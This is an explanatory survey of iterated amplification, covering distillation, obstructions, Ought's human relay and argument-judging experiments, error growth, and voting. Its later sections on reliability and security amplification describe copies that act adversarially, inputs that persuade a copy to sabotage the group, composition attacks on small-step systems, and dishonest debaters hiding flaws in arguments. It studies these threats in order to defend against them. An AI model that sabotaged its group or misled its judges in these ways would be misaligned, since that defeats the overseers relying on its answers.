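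Copying the winning responses may also be a poor way to distil a group's work. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trained models to prefer the majority's reasoning over the minority's, and found this more effective than training them only to imitate the majority. It reports gains of 21.51 per cent for single models on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, and 26.87 per cent for groups on MATH. These results suggest that one agent can learn a good deal from its group, but they don't show how much a second round would add.

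The longest run of improvement comes from simpler problems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models in rounds on the models' own solutions to gradually harder problems. Models that began with 10-digit addition reached 100 digits "without apparent saturation". In some cases, training only on the correct solutions made performance on harder problems grow exponentially from round to round.

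In this loop, the model attempts problems slightly harder than those it has learned, and its solutions become the next training data. No overseer splits a problem among helpers. Addition is also an easy case for a limited budget, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of digits. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time takes about ten times as many steps for a 100-digit sum as for a 10-digit one, so its budget grows along with the problem. Adding one variable to a quantified formula makes the question only slightly longer but can double the work.

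## Which tasks stay out of reach however often the step is repeated?

With perfect distillation, a hundred rounds can give an agent the answers that an enormous tree of people would produce. But each person in the tree still works for only a few hours, and some tasks may be impossible for any number of such people working together. Christiano's 2016 proposal defines reachability and obstruction to study this question.

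### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano starts with a class of agents and a way to compare them. Agent A is at least as good as agent B, written A ⪰ B, if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation that we think might arise in practice. An agent C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, so one amplification of A is at least as good as C.
- Some agent B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

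The aim is to make as many agents as possible reachable from the empty agent ∅.

The second condition lets developers discard A⁺ and amplify B even if A⁺ is better. This fits real training, where the new agent is usually a little worse than the group it imitates. Choosing the weaker agent can also be an advantage, because it may be a more useful helper. We might prefer an agent that writes excellent twenty-page answers to one that writes good half-page answers, but a leader with ten minutes per helper would get more from the second. One commenter objected that the definition is of little use unless somebody can find the right weaker agent to amplify, and doubted that this was feasible.

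An obstruction is a division of the agents into a weaker group 𝓛 and a stronger group 𝓗, such that no amplification of an agent in 𝓛 is as good as any agent in 𝓗. A chain that starts in 𝓛 therefore never leaves it. Conversely, if C is not reachable from A, there is an obstruction with A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗. To construct it, we put A and everything reachable from A into 𝓛, and everything else into 𝓗. If amplifying an agent in 𝓛 produced something as good as an agent in 𝓗, the agent in 𝓗 would be reachable from A and so would already be in 𝓛.

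Proving an obstruction requires showing that every agent in the weaker group fails even when amplified, so a single failed step isn't enough. In round 2 of the card-shuffling example, the overseer couldn't say where a card would be after 13 shuffles because its helpers had learned to answer only for 2 and 3 shuffles. But the weaker group, the agents that can't answer for 13 shuffles, also includes some that can answer for 6, and amplifying one of those produces an agent that can answer for 13.

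A small change to the example creates a task that stays out of reach. Suppose the overseer can look up only the result of two shuffles. The agent still learns the result of 4 shuffles, then 6, 8 and so on, but never of an odd number. The lookups show that two shuffles move a card from place 1 to 2, then to 5, to 3, and back to 1. They move a card from place 4 to 7, then to 8, to 6, and back to 4. A single shuffle could therefore send the card in place 1 to 4, 6, 7 or 8, and each possibility gives a different answer for 13 shuffles. The helpers have the same facts as the overseer, so the agent from the hundredth round is still guessing. Here 𝓛 contains the agents whose answers depend only on pairs of shuffles, and 𝓗 contains those that do better than guessing on some odd number of shuffles.

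### A question too long to ask

Christiano gives the example of a person whose brain holds a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. You can read a string to this person at one bit per second, and the person then tells you the value of f for that string. There is no other way to find it.

Let N be the length of one amplification step in seconds, so N is 86,400 for a step that lasts a day. Let 𝓛 be the set of agents that somebody could build with a lookup service for f that accepts strings of up to N bits. Amplifying one of these agents combines its abilities with at most N seconds of a person's attention, during which they can hear at most N bits. Somebody could therefore also build the amplified agent with the lookup service, so it belongs to 𝓛 too. By induction, no number of rounds produces an agent that does better than a coin toss on strings of 86,401 bits.

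Splitting the string between two helpers doesn't work, because f is random and its values for the two halves give no information about its value for the whole. It would work for a function with more structure. If f indicated whether a string had an even number of ones, each helper could compute it for one half, and the leader could combine the answers immediately. Lengthening the step to two days only raises the limit to 172,800 bits.

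Real people may have skills that are a little like f. Someone who learned a task through long practice may be able to do it only when given the kind of input they practised on, and may not know how they do it. Christiano accepts that amplification can't extract such a skill through short exchanges and would have to rebuild it from scratch. But he thinks this matters less than it seems if the skill depends on facts about the outside world, because nobody expected amplification to discover such facts by thought alone, and developers can give the system data. He wants to know whether people who had never learned the skill could work out how to do the task, given enough copies and the same data.

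An agent that can interact with someone for only a day may be unable to learn what that person values, however clever it is, because the answer might depend on long reflection or even neuroscience. Christiano doesn't consider this obstacle important, because he thinks an agent needs only a basic understanding of human preferences to keep people in control and avoid falling behind its competitors, and it can learn the rest later. He admits that until then it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things. One commenter thought the risk was greater, because computers think so fast that formal human control might not count for much.

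### Ideas that take longer than a day to learn

The random function proves that obstructions exist, but nobody needs to know its values. Christiano was more interested in ideas that are slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand. His example was a group of people trying to write a relativity textbook when each has only one day to work and none of them knows calculus.

Repeated amplification from ∅ only produces arrangements of copies of one person, so if no such arrangement could write the book, no number of rounds will produce an agent that can. The natural plan is for at least one copy to learn the theory and write it down, but a day may be too short for that. If it is, the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would together have to write a correct explanation of a theory that none of them knew. Christiano says only that this "sounds like a hard problem".

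In 2018 a critic of the approach made a similar challenge more specific. The critic imagined copies that run for one day each, start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of them. The critic chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. The acceleration of a car gives some idea of a second derivative, but not enough to design an algorithm.

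The critic allowed one way for the copies to succeed: they could carry out the steps of a more intelligent program that none of them understood. But they would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Whether the result would still share their good intentions is a separate question. The critic also doubted that any number of people with an IQ of 90, given one day each, would invent fire or the wheel.

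Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about whether people can split up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and his critic made different predictions. Hessian-free optimisation wasn't a suitable test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

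He answered in more detail in a later discussion, arguing that people can distribute anything they can formalise. Calculus has exact rules, so a derivation can be split into thousands of small steps, each simple enough for someone who has seen one rule and two lines of working. On this view, a mathematician's intuition is a faster way to reach conclusions that also follow from the formal rules, and a large tree has enough labour to work through the rules instead.

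This is a good answer for checking a derivation, but it is less convincing for deciding what to derive, because someone has to think of a method before anyone can check it. Christiano suggests that a large enough group can replace insight with brute force, with some copies proposing candidates, even at random, and others evaluating them. The copies then need a reliable way to recognise a good idea. That may be fairly easy for a training algorithm, since they can run it and measure the error. To judge a textbook, the evaluators would need much of the understanding that its writers lacked.

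General relativity also differs from f in a way that favours Christiano. The theory has parts, and people have been finding better ways to explain them for a century. Nobody has proved that it can't be divided into one-day pieces, so the example is only a possible obstruction.

### Work that is hard to hand over

A related objection is that a person may have to learn a lot before continuing someone else's work. If each copy has T hours and needs r hours to catch up, it has T − r hours left for new work. At T = 8 and r = 6, the copies progress at a quarter of the speed of someone who never has to catch up. At r = 8, they make no progress, however many copies there are.

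One forum participant compared short-lived copies to alchemists in a story who spend most of their lives learning what earlier alchemists knew. The participant thought that copies with about a week to live might manage if catching up took only a day or two, but that half an hour would be far more restrictive. Another participant could imagine scientific problems where even a week is too short, because each copy would spend it digesting earlier results and then vanish, leaving the next to do the same.

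Some searches are easy to hand over. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints, keeps its whole state in one table of numbers. One worker can take the table a step further and pass it on, just as the helpers in the comet example passed on a position and a velocity. But in many searches, the state also includes the places already tried and what the searcher concluded about where to look next. The participant suspected that most creative work in science and engineering is like this.

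The participant also pointed to searches in which exploring one branch provides information about another. AlphaGo Zero's network doesn't change during a game, so in principle separate workers could each examine a branch and report back. A program that refined its judgement during the search would need to pass information between branches, whereas a delegation tree allows messages only between a copy and its helpers.

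Christiano replied that a worker on one branch can find out what happened on another by asking a helper to do that branch's work again. This works, but without stored answers it takes a lot of computation. Suppose two lines of research advance in stages, and each stage depends on the previous stage of both. Working out one result at stage 30 by repeating everything takes about a billion runs, although there are only about 60 different results. Christiano answered that the computation needed for the imaginary tree doesn't matter, since training runs only a few steps at a time and the agent has already learned the rest. That is right if distillation can store those results within the agent's budget.

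He also proposed spreading the state over many people. Someone could work with "the theory that satisfies both A and B" while one helper was responsible for A and another for B. He asked for examples of scientific understanding that short-lived people couldn't share in this way. In a different discussion, an engineer described something like an example. On the engineer's projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and problems with a chip sometimes disappeared once somebody realised the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could work like this because they constantly explained things to each other until their knowledge overlapped. The engineer expected 100 people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely, since nobody would understand enough of the project to notice such connections.

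### External memory and meta-execution

Christiano's first proposed remedy is a large external memory that the copies share. They can exchange pointers to its contents and run ordinary programs on the stored data. A leader could ask a helper whether an array looks different from random bytes without reading any of the array itself. In principle this adds a good deal of computing power, but the leader still has to decide what to ask.

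Meta-execution goes further by splitting up the decisions of each copy. The system stores the question "What should an agent in this state do after receiving this input?" as a tree of short messages joined by pointers, and shows an agent only the top message. The agent may open another message, start a new agent, send a message to an agent, or reply. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next, and finishes by replying with what the original agent should do.

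Ought shows that a question can be split into pieces so small that no copy has to see the entire question. For example, "Read this book and tell me why…" becomes a pointer to its first word and a pointer to the remaining words. The first word is in turn a pointer to its first letter, R, and a pointer to the remaining letters.

Output can be just as piecemeal. To turn a stored answer into text, Christiano's program requests the first character, then the rest of the string. If it doesn't get a plain character, it can request the character's numerical code and work that out with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number is zero and whether it is even. If the number is halved after each pair of questions and any remainder is dropped, identifying the letter S, whose code is 83, takes 15 questions. The five letters of "Sugar" would take 75 questions, each sent to an agent.

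The extra layer multiplies the work. If an ordinary tree takes 1,000 actions to answer a question, and the copies need 1,000 runs to decide on each action, the total is a million runs. Christiano's scheme limits the total by giving the first agent a budget of, say, 10⁹ operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses an operation, and an agent that asks a question must hand over part of its own budget for answering it. Agents return what they don't use.

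The system can avoid some of this computation. Ought observes that if a copy chose its action without opening a pointer, the system can store that action and reuse it whatever the pointer contains. For example, "Look at the first word" is a sensible first action for nearly any question, so the system needs to work it out only once.

Ought also considered a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, so that copies can look for faults that no copy could notice from its own place in the tree. But understanding a huge computation in small pieces is itself the sort of hard problem the tree was built to solve, so the command might only help a group that was already good at this.

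None of these methods removes the obstacle that the random function poses. A pointer can refer to a string of 100,000 bits, but the person who knows f still hears only one bit per second. Similarly, shared memory can hold a complete calculus course, but each copy still has only one day to read it.

### Overseers who see only a few words

Meta-execution is partly a safety measure. If seeing a whole message would cause a person to malfunction, copies may be able to analyse it safely in pieces. Researchers call this general approach low-bandwidth oversight, because the overseer sees only a very short input in each run, much less than in high-bandwidth oversight.

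Short inputs make the problem of practised skills much worse. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance, but if each copy of the radiologist sees only one small square of the scan, no copy can use that ability. The copies would have to write down an explicit method for combining facts about small squares, much like writing an image-recognition program by hand. They could learn from a large collection of labelled scans, as Christiano's answer about outside data suggests, but their skill as radiologists would help them little.

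Longer inputs let the copies use more of what the person knows, but give the overseer less protection from harmful inputs. High bandwidth also doesn't settle the argument about one-day copies, because those copies could look at whole pages of calculus and the critic didn't assume short inputs.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested some of these ideas with people in a relay it ran between September and November 2018. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to somebody who hadn't seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for the problems in the relay.

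The experiment's 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or 288 turns, which is an average of 72 minutes per problem. They divided this time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The organisers didn't rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, but they concluded that it was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

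On a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 people spent nearly seven hours and made substantial progress, but one line of their program wrongly marked the first digit of each number as unused. The program had become too complicated to understand in ten minutes, so none of the players found the mistake, though someone who had written the whole program might have noticed it. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler doesn't accept.

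A player later recalled ten-page documents that had no clear next step and sometimes took the whole turn to read. The player made most progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the full problem. Splitting off such tasks is good decomposition, but the players had to discover it for themselves. They also began to label their notes and cross out abandoned ideas, so they might have improved with practice.

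The relay was a single chain, so it tested handing work over more directly than it tested delegation. It also had no fixed decomposition, no experienced overseer and no training. One of the organisers said that the experiment didn't answer the larger scientific question, since the poor results could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Judging an argument in pieces

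Ought (2020) next reported an experiment in which people evaluated arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was, given the evidence shown.

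At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw quotations about one subclaim, while others decided whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
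|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges at depth 0 were guessing when asked whether each claim was true or false, and they got 20 of 51 right. The quotations helped, so people who saw only parts of an argument could tell some good arguments from bad ones. But most true claims still failed, and Ought warns that the results don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1.

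The figures also overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the judgments. At depth 2, the best result came from rejecting any step whose lowest estimate was under about 23 per cent. With other reasonable rules, accuracy fell to 59 or 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

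The obstructions are easier to see in individual mistakes than in the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The full review made this clear, but the evidence was scattered over about 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could convey it. In another case, a paragraph listed the many small cruelties a film's heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole praised the film, though no single sentence did. Ought attributed some errors of this kind to fundamental limits of small trees, and hoped that larger trees would leave room to discuss such passages.

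Other errors had more ordinary causes: mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the evidence contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures of true claims under a more lenient rule. The judges also had the easier half of the job, because people who had read the whole review had already split up the work for them. Christiano thinks the difference between the two halves is smaller than it looks, since a group that can evaluate arguments can use that ability to build them, but the experiment didn't test whether the judges could do the splitting themselves.

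### Are companies a fair comparison?

In 2022 an alignment researcher published a deliberately one-sided attack on the whole approach, arguing that ordinary working life had already refuted it. The researcher described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and said that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly large groups divide up intellectual work. The researcher argued that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but they fail because coordination is difficult and because it is hard to specify one person's job without knowing the details of everyone else's.

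The researcher's main example was writing a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. The researcher expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two working together. People have had centuries and plenty of money to find a general method for combining two people's expertise, whether those of an owner and a lawyer or a product designer and an engineer, but they haven't found one.

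The critic also cited the relay as evidence. A player had told the critic that the notes were mostly useless and that problems were usually solved when one person, often the same one, ignored the notes and did everything in one turn. The published examples are more mixed. On a problem called Prize Strings, three successive players built on each other's work and got the right answer.

Several readers objected that groups achieve things individuals can't. The critic agreed that 100 people can do more in a month than one, and that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But a company can let one employee spend months on a difficult part. In an amplification tree nobody has months, so every part has to divide into small pieces, and one part that can't be divided is enough to stop the project.

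Defenders answered that the copies in a tree, unlike employees, all want the same thing, whereas economic theories of the firm explain most inefficiency by conflicting interests. The critic replied that even people with shared goals struggle to learn what is burdensome for each other. Another reader gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating what was safe, until they put a price on each unit of infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves.

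Developers can also design one elaborate procedure and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. The critic agreed but added that if the case for amplification depends on better procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority.

The defenders' most important reply was that a group far larger than any human organisation could use completely different strategies. About 100 rounds can represent 10³⁰ people, and one defender suggested that this many copies of the business owner might write as good a contract as an expert could. The critic answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and wanted a positive reason to expect the trend to reverse.

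Inefficiency alone wouldn't stop 10³⁰ copies from getting a lot done. One reader guessed, from a few projects with up to 100 people, that output grows with the square root of the number of members. If that rule held for 10³⁰ copies, which is a very large extrapolation, they would do the work of 10¹⁵ people. But this calculation assumes that the work can be divided. The copies of the business owner would also need access to the law, since they couldn't work out what a statute contains just by thinking.

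The same point limits what small experiments can show. Before anyone had played the relay, one of the defenders predicted that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players, and might never be solved. The defender later said that success would have seemed much more likely with 30 minutes per person. Another reader asked whether iterated amplification could work even if people with limited time never managed to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read, and the defender said yes. On this account, Ought never expected a small group to succeed without extra tricks, such as stored strategies and automated decomposition, and it chose tests that would be encouraging if they succeeded rather than tests that would be decisive if they failed.

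That is a fair defence against the relay results, but it leaves the theory with little support from experiments on people, and it works only if the players failed for lack of labour. In that case, a tree of 10³⁰ people might solve Pandigital Step Numbers where 41 failed. But if each player needed to hold more of the program in mind than anyone can learn in ten minutes, extra players would be as useless as extra helpers listening to pieces of a random string. Ought gave everyone the same ten minutes, but an experiment could separate these explanations by varying the length of each turn while keeping the total hours fixed.

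## Do mistakes shrink or grow as steps are added?

Mistakes grow with every level of delegation unless something corrects them. Suppose each copy makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its runs, each question needs two subanswers, and the final answer is right only if every run is right. A tree of depth d has N = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 runs, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99ᴺ. This is 97 per cent at depth 1, 53 per cent at depth 5 and about one in a billion at depth 10. For a depth-10 tree to be right nine times in ten, each copy could make only one mistake in about 19,000 runs.

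Mistakes do less harm in some tasks. When the worker divided the search for a factor among 24 helpers, only one helper's stretch of primes contained 7,907. If each helper has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking a factor, the group still finds it 99 per cent of the time, because only that helper can miss it. The worker can also catch a false report with one division. But in the card-shuffling task, one wrong place anywhere in the tree almost always leads to a wrong final answer, and in the 2018 experiments accuracy fell slightly with each level.

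### An early test with GPT-3

EleutherAI, a research group, measured the decline on arithmetic with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. Given ten solved examples, it either gave the answer immediately or simplified the expression step by step in writing. A second test used functions that each called the previous function twice. Separate runs of GPT-3 worked out which values a function needed and then combined them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

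| Depth | Expressions, step by step | Expressions, directly | Functions, split among runs | Functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Writing out the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and nearly eleven times at depth 3. So splitting the work helped relatively more on harder expressions, even though most of the answers there were still wrong. Extra computation alone didn't explain the gain, because GPT-3 did slightly worse when the direct prompts were padded with blank tokens to give it as much processing time.

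If each layer of nesting had been as hard as the first, accuracy would have fallen from 66 per cent to 44 and then 29. Accuracy fell faster than that because longer expressions also made the individual steps harder. At depth 3, GPT-3 wrote the wrong number of steps or an unreadable step in 46 per cent of its responses, often because it made errors with the brackets.

Only the second test involved delegation, because a single run wrote all the steps in the first. The second test's low scores may be partly due to the prompts. One worked example gave f(5) as 5 but then used the correct value, 44, in the calculation. Splitting also gave no clear benefit on MathQA's word problems, where GPT-3 stayed close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A single step could require knowing that distance is speed multiplied by time, and the worked solutions often left such steps out.

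GPT-3 is several generations old, so its exact scores matter little now, but the test illustrates a condition that still applies. Splitting a problem helps only if the pieces are easier than the whole and the model solves each one very reliably.

### Correcting each step by vote

One way to make the pieces more reliable is to put every question to three copies and pass on the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this is

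3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent. The tree is then right 98 per cent of the time at depth 5 and 54 per cent at depth 10. With five copies per question, the figure at depth 10 rises to 98 per cent, for five times as many runs as the tree without voting.

The copies have to vote on every question in the tree. Running the whole depth-10 tree three times and voting only on the final answers would not help, because almost all of them would be wrong.

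*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) used voting on a very long chain of steps, the solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 1 per cent of its moves wrong would typically make its first mistake after about 100 moves.

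Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, produced one move. The prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the new positions, and the system put both into the next prompt. This is a relay, like the one in which helpers calculated a comet's path.

For every move, the system collected replies until one answer was ahead of all the others by k votes. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

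1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the whole solution is right 99.9 per cent of the time. With p = 0.99, a lead of three gives only a 34 per cent chance of a perfect solution, but a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it only about doubles when the number of steps rises from a million to a trillion.

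Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. In their tests, about 10 per cent of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent of shorter ones. When a model writes several paragraphs about moving one disk, its reasoning is usually muddled. With k = 3, the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

Several features made the puzzle suitable:

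- The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to split the problem.
- Every step was about equally small, and adding disks didn't make single moves harder.
- The positions of 20 disks fit into a short message, and a copy needed to know almost nothing else.
- Each step had one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches.

The size of the steps matters a great deal. If each copy had made 1,000 moves before a vote, with a 1 per cent error rate per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would have been free of errors. Hardly any two of the replies put to a vote would have agreed.

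The researchers acknowledge that a short program can also solve Towers of Hanoi almost instantly. They wanted to know whether a model could reliably carry out a very long plan, and left finding the plan to future work. Their result shows that long chains of model calls don't have to fail, at least when somebody already knows how to divide the task. Nobody has a list of a million small steps, each with one right answer, for a question about economic policy.

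### Copies that make the same mistakes

Voting relies on the copies making independent mistakes, but copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Suppose half of the 1 per cent error rate comes from questions that mislead every copy, and the other half is random. A majority of three would then be wrong on about 0.51 per cent of questions, and a majority of 1,000 would still be wrong on 0.5 per cent. At depth 5, the tree would be right about 73 per cent of the time, instead of 98 per cent with independent mistakes.

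Voting increases the error rate on some questions. If a copy gives the same wrong answer to a question 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three copies gives it 78 per cent of the time.

Even the Hanoi experiment showed signs of shared mistakes. In a preliminary test, two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves never got the same move wrong. But in the full solution, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent mistakes would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these shared mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each copy, which may help when a particular phrasing causes the mistake but won't when the model lacks a fact or an idea.

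### Errors passed from round to round

Training adds another source of mistakes, because the new agent learns the group's answers imperfectly. Let q be the chance that neither the overseer nor the distillation introduces a new mistake on a question, and let aₙ be the agent's accuracy after round n. The first agent has no helpers, so a₁ = q. In later rounds, the overseer also needs two correct subanswers from the previous agent:

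aₙ₊₁ = q × aₙ²

This gives aₙ = qᵐ, where m = 2ⁿ − 1. With q = 0.99, accuracy is 73 per cent after five rounds and 0.003 per cent after ten. An ordinary tree with one level fewer than the number of rounds has the same accuracy. Distillation avoids nearly all the runs but doesn't prevent any of the mistakes, and its own errors count as if every copy in the imaginary tree had made them.

Now suppose the overseer asks three copies each subquestion and takes the majority answer. If the agent is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability v = 3e² − 2e³, and the next agent is wrong with probability

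1 − q(1 − v)².

With q = 0.99, the error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 1.07 per cent and stays there. Voting can't undo mistakes from the latest distillation, but it can stop earlier ones from accumulating. This works only while new mistakes affect less than about 4.7 per cent of questions in each round. Above that, errors grow faster than a majority of three can correct them.

The calculation again assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, which is hard to justify for a trained network. If the agent has learned a wrong answer, all three copies may repeat it, and the next agent will learn from the result. Christiano and colleagues trained all the levels in parallel, which offers some protection. The agent keeps training on easy questions while it learns harder ones, so it can still correct an early mistake.

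### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano gave the name reliability amplification to the problem of making a group more dependable than its members. He was mainly concerned with bad behaviour, which is more serious than an arithmetic error. He imagined an agent that is benign with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts like an adversary. More exactly, its behaviour is within total variation distance ε of a benign agent's, so the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two. The aim is to combine copies of this agent into one that is about as capable but much closer to benign.

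In his proposal, three copies discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most votes. With ε = 1 per cent, there is about a 3 per cent chance that one of the three is an adversary. Choosing among the three suggestions at random would therefore give a 1 per cent risk of taking the bad one. But if the two benign copies reject the bad suggestion nine times in ten, the risk falls to about 0.3 per cent. Two adversaries could win the vote, but the chance of having two is only about 0.03 per cent.

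One reader objected that three identical agents can't be usefully combined because the method needs independent results, and Christiano agreed. In his formulation, an agent is benign only if it behaves well on every input, and the failures come from chance. Inputs that reliably make the agent fail are a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

Even when copies fail independently, voting on decisions is harder than voting on sums, because many different answers can be good. In Christiano's example, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't recognise a good answer other than their own, they can't reduce the risk of a bad answer below 1 per cent.

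A series of decisions is harder still. Three copies may have three different plans, each sensible if the copy that made it carries it through. Once the group has taken the first step of one plan, it depends on the copy that made that plan, and the other two may not know how to continue if that copy fails. Christiano proposes that the copies agree on a plan any of them could follow.

The members also need similar abilities. If one agent is malicious and far cleverer than the others, it may persuade them to approve a proposal whose danger they can't see. Discussion also uses part of the budget. An eight-hour worker who spends two hours on the other copies' proposals has six left for her own work.

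So each reliability step costs some capability, while each capability step costs some reliability. Christiano supposes that a capability step adds Δ′ to the agent's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a reliability step subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by R. The agent can improve on both measures if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose a capability step adds 10 points and triples the failure rate, while a reliability step subtracts 4 points and divides the failure rate by nine. Two capability steps and one reliability step then add 16 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. Christiano thought that real methods would quite plausibly satisfy the condition, but he was far from certain.

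He expected less trouble if developers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with the overseer scoring its actions. An overseer who gives a wrong score one time in 100 changes the average score by only about 0.01, so the agent should still learn to avoid very bad actions.

### Security amplification

A group of copies offers no protection against an argument that would persuade each of them. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls a series of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating honestly. If an argument would convince one copy to sabotage the group's work, it would also convince all ten copies in a group that saw it.

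His solution is to prevent any copy from seeing the whole argument. Suppose we can measure the complexity of a question, and the simplest attack on one copy has complexity kᴬ. If the group breaks every complicated input into pieces with complexity below kᴬ, no copy ever sees an attack. An attacker then has to find a more complicated input that still works after being broken up. Building groups out of groups should raise the required complexity further, until nobody can find an attack.

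Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability of arriving at Q when choosing questions at random. He allows any method of choosing that isn't actively malicious, but half the time the method is to choose another question at random and take one of its subquestions.

Under this definition, a subquestion is simpler than the original if many different questions lead to it. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so someone who sees it can't easily guess the original. If every question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano said this couldn't be the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one.

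The pieces must also be safe. One person who tries a question every 30 seconds during working hours can test about 200,000 in a year. Christiano thought that developers with ten people and some effort to look for dangerous questions could test the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contained no attack, but quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. A limit of 10⁸ is tight, since there are more than 300 million strings of six letters.

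Christiano proposed breaking up the questions by meta-execution, and accepted that the copies would lose practised skills such as translation. He later added that meta-execution wouldn't be enough on its own, although he still considered the general approach plausible.

One objection comes from computer security. Attackers can sometimes take over a program without adding any code, by making pieces of its existing code run in an order its programmers never intended. Another researcher suspected that any system of small steps flexible enough to answer general questions would be vulnerable to a similar attack. Each copy could follow its instructions while the attacker's input determined what the copies computed together. Limiting what each copy sees might even make such an attack harder to notice.

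### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Some failures can happen even when every copy is careful and no input is hostile. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems before judges who couldn't solve the problems themselves. A dishonest debater could often build an argument for a conclusion that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

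A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Tests show that it isn't prime, yet a dishonest debater can pick a suitable number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number.

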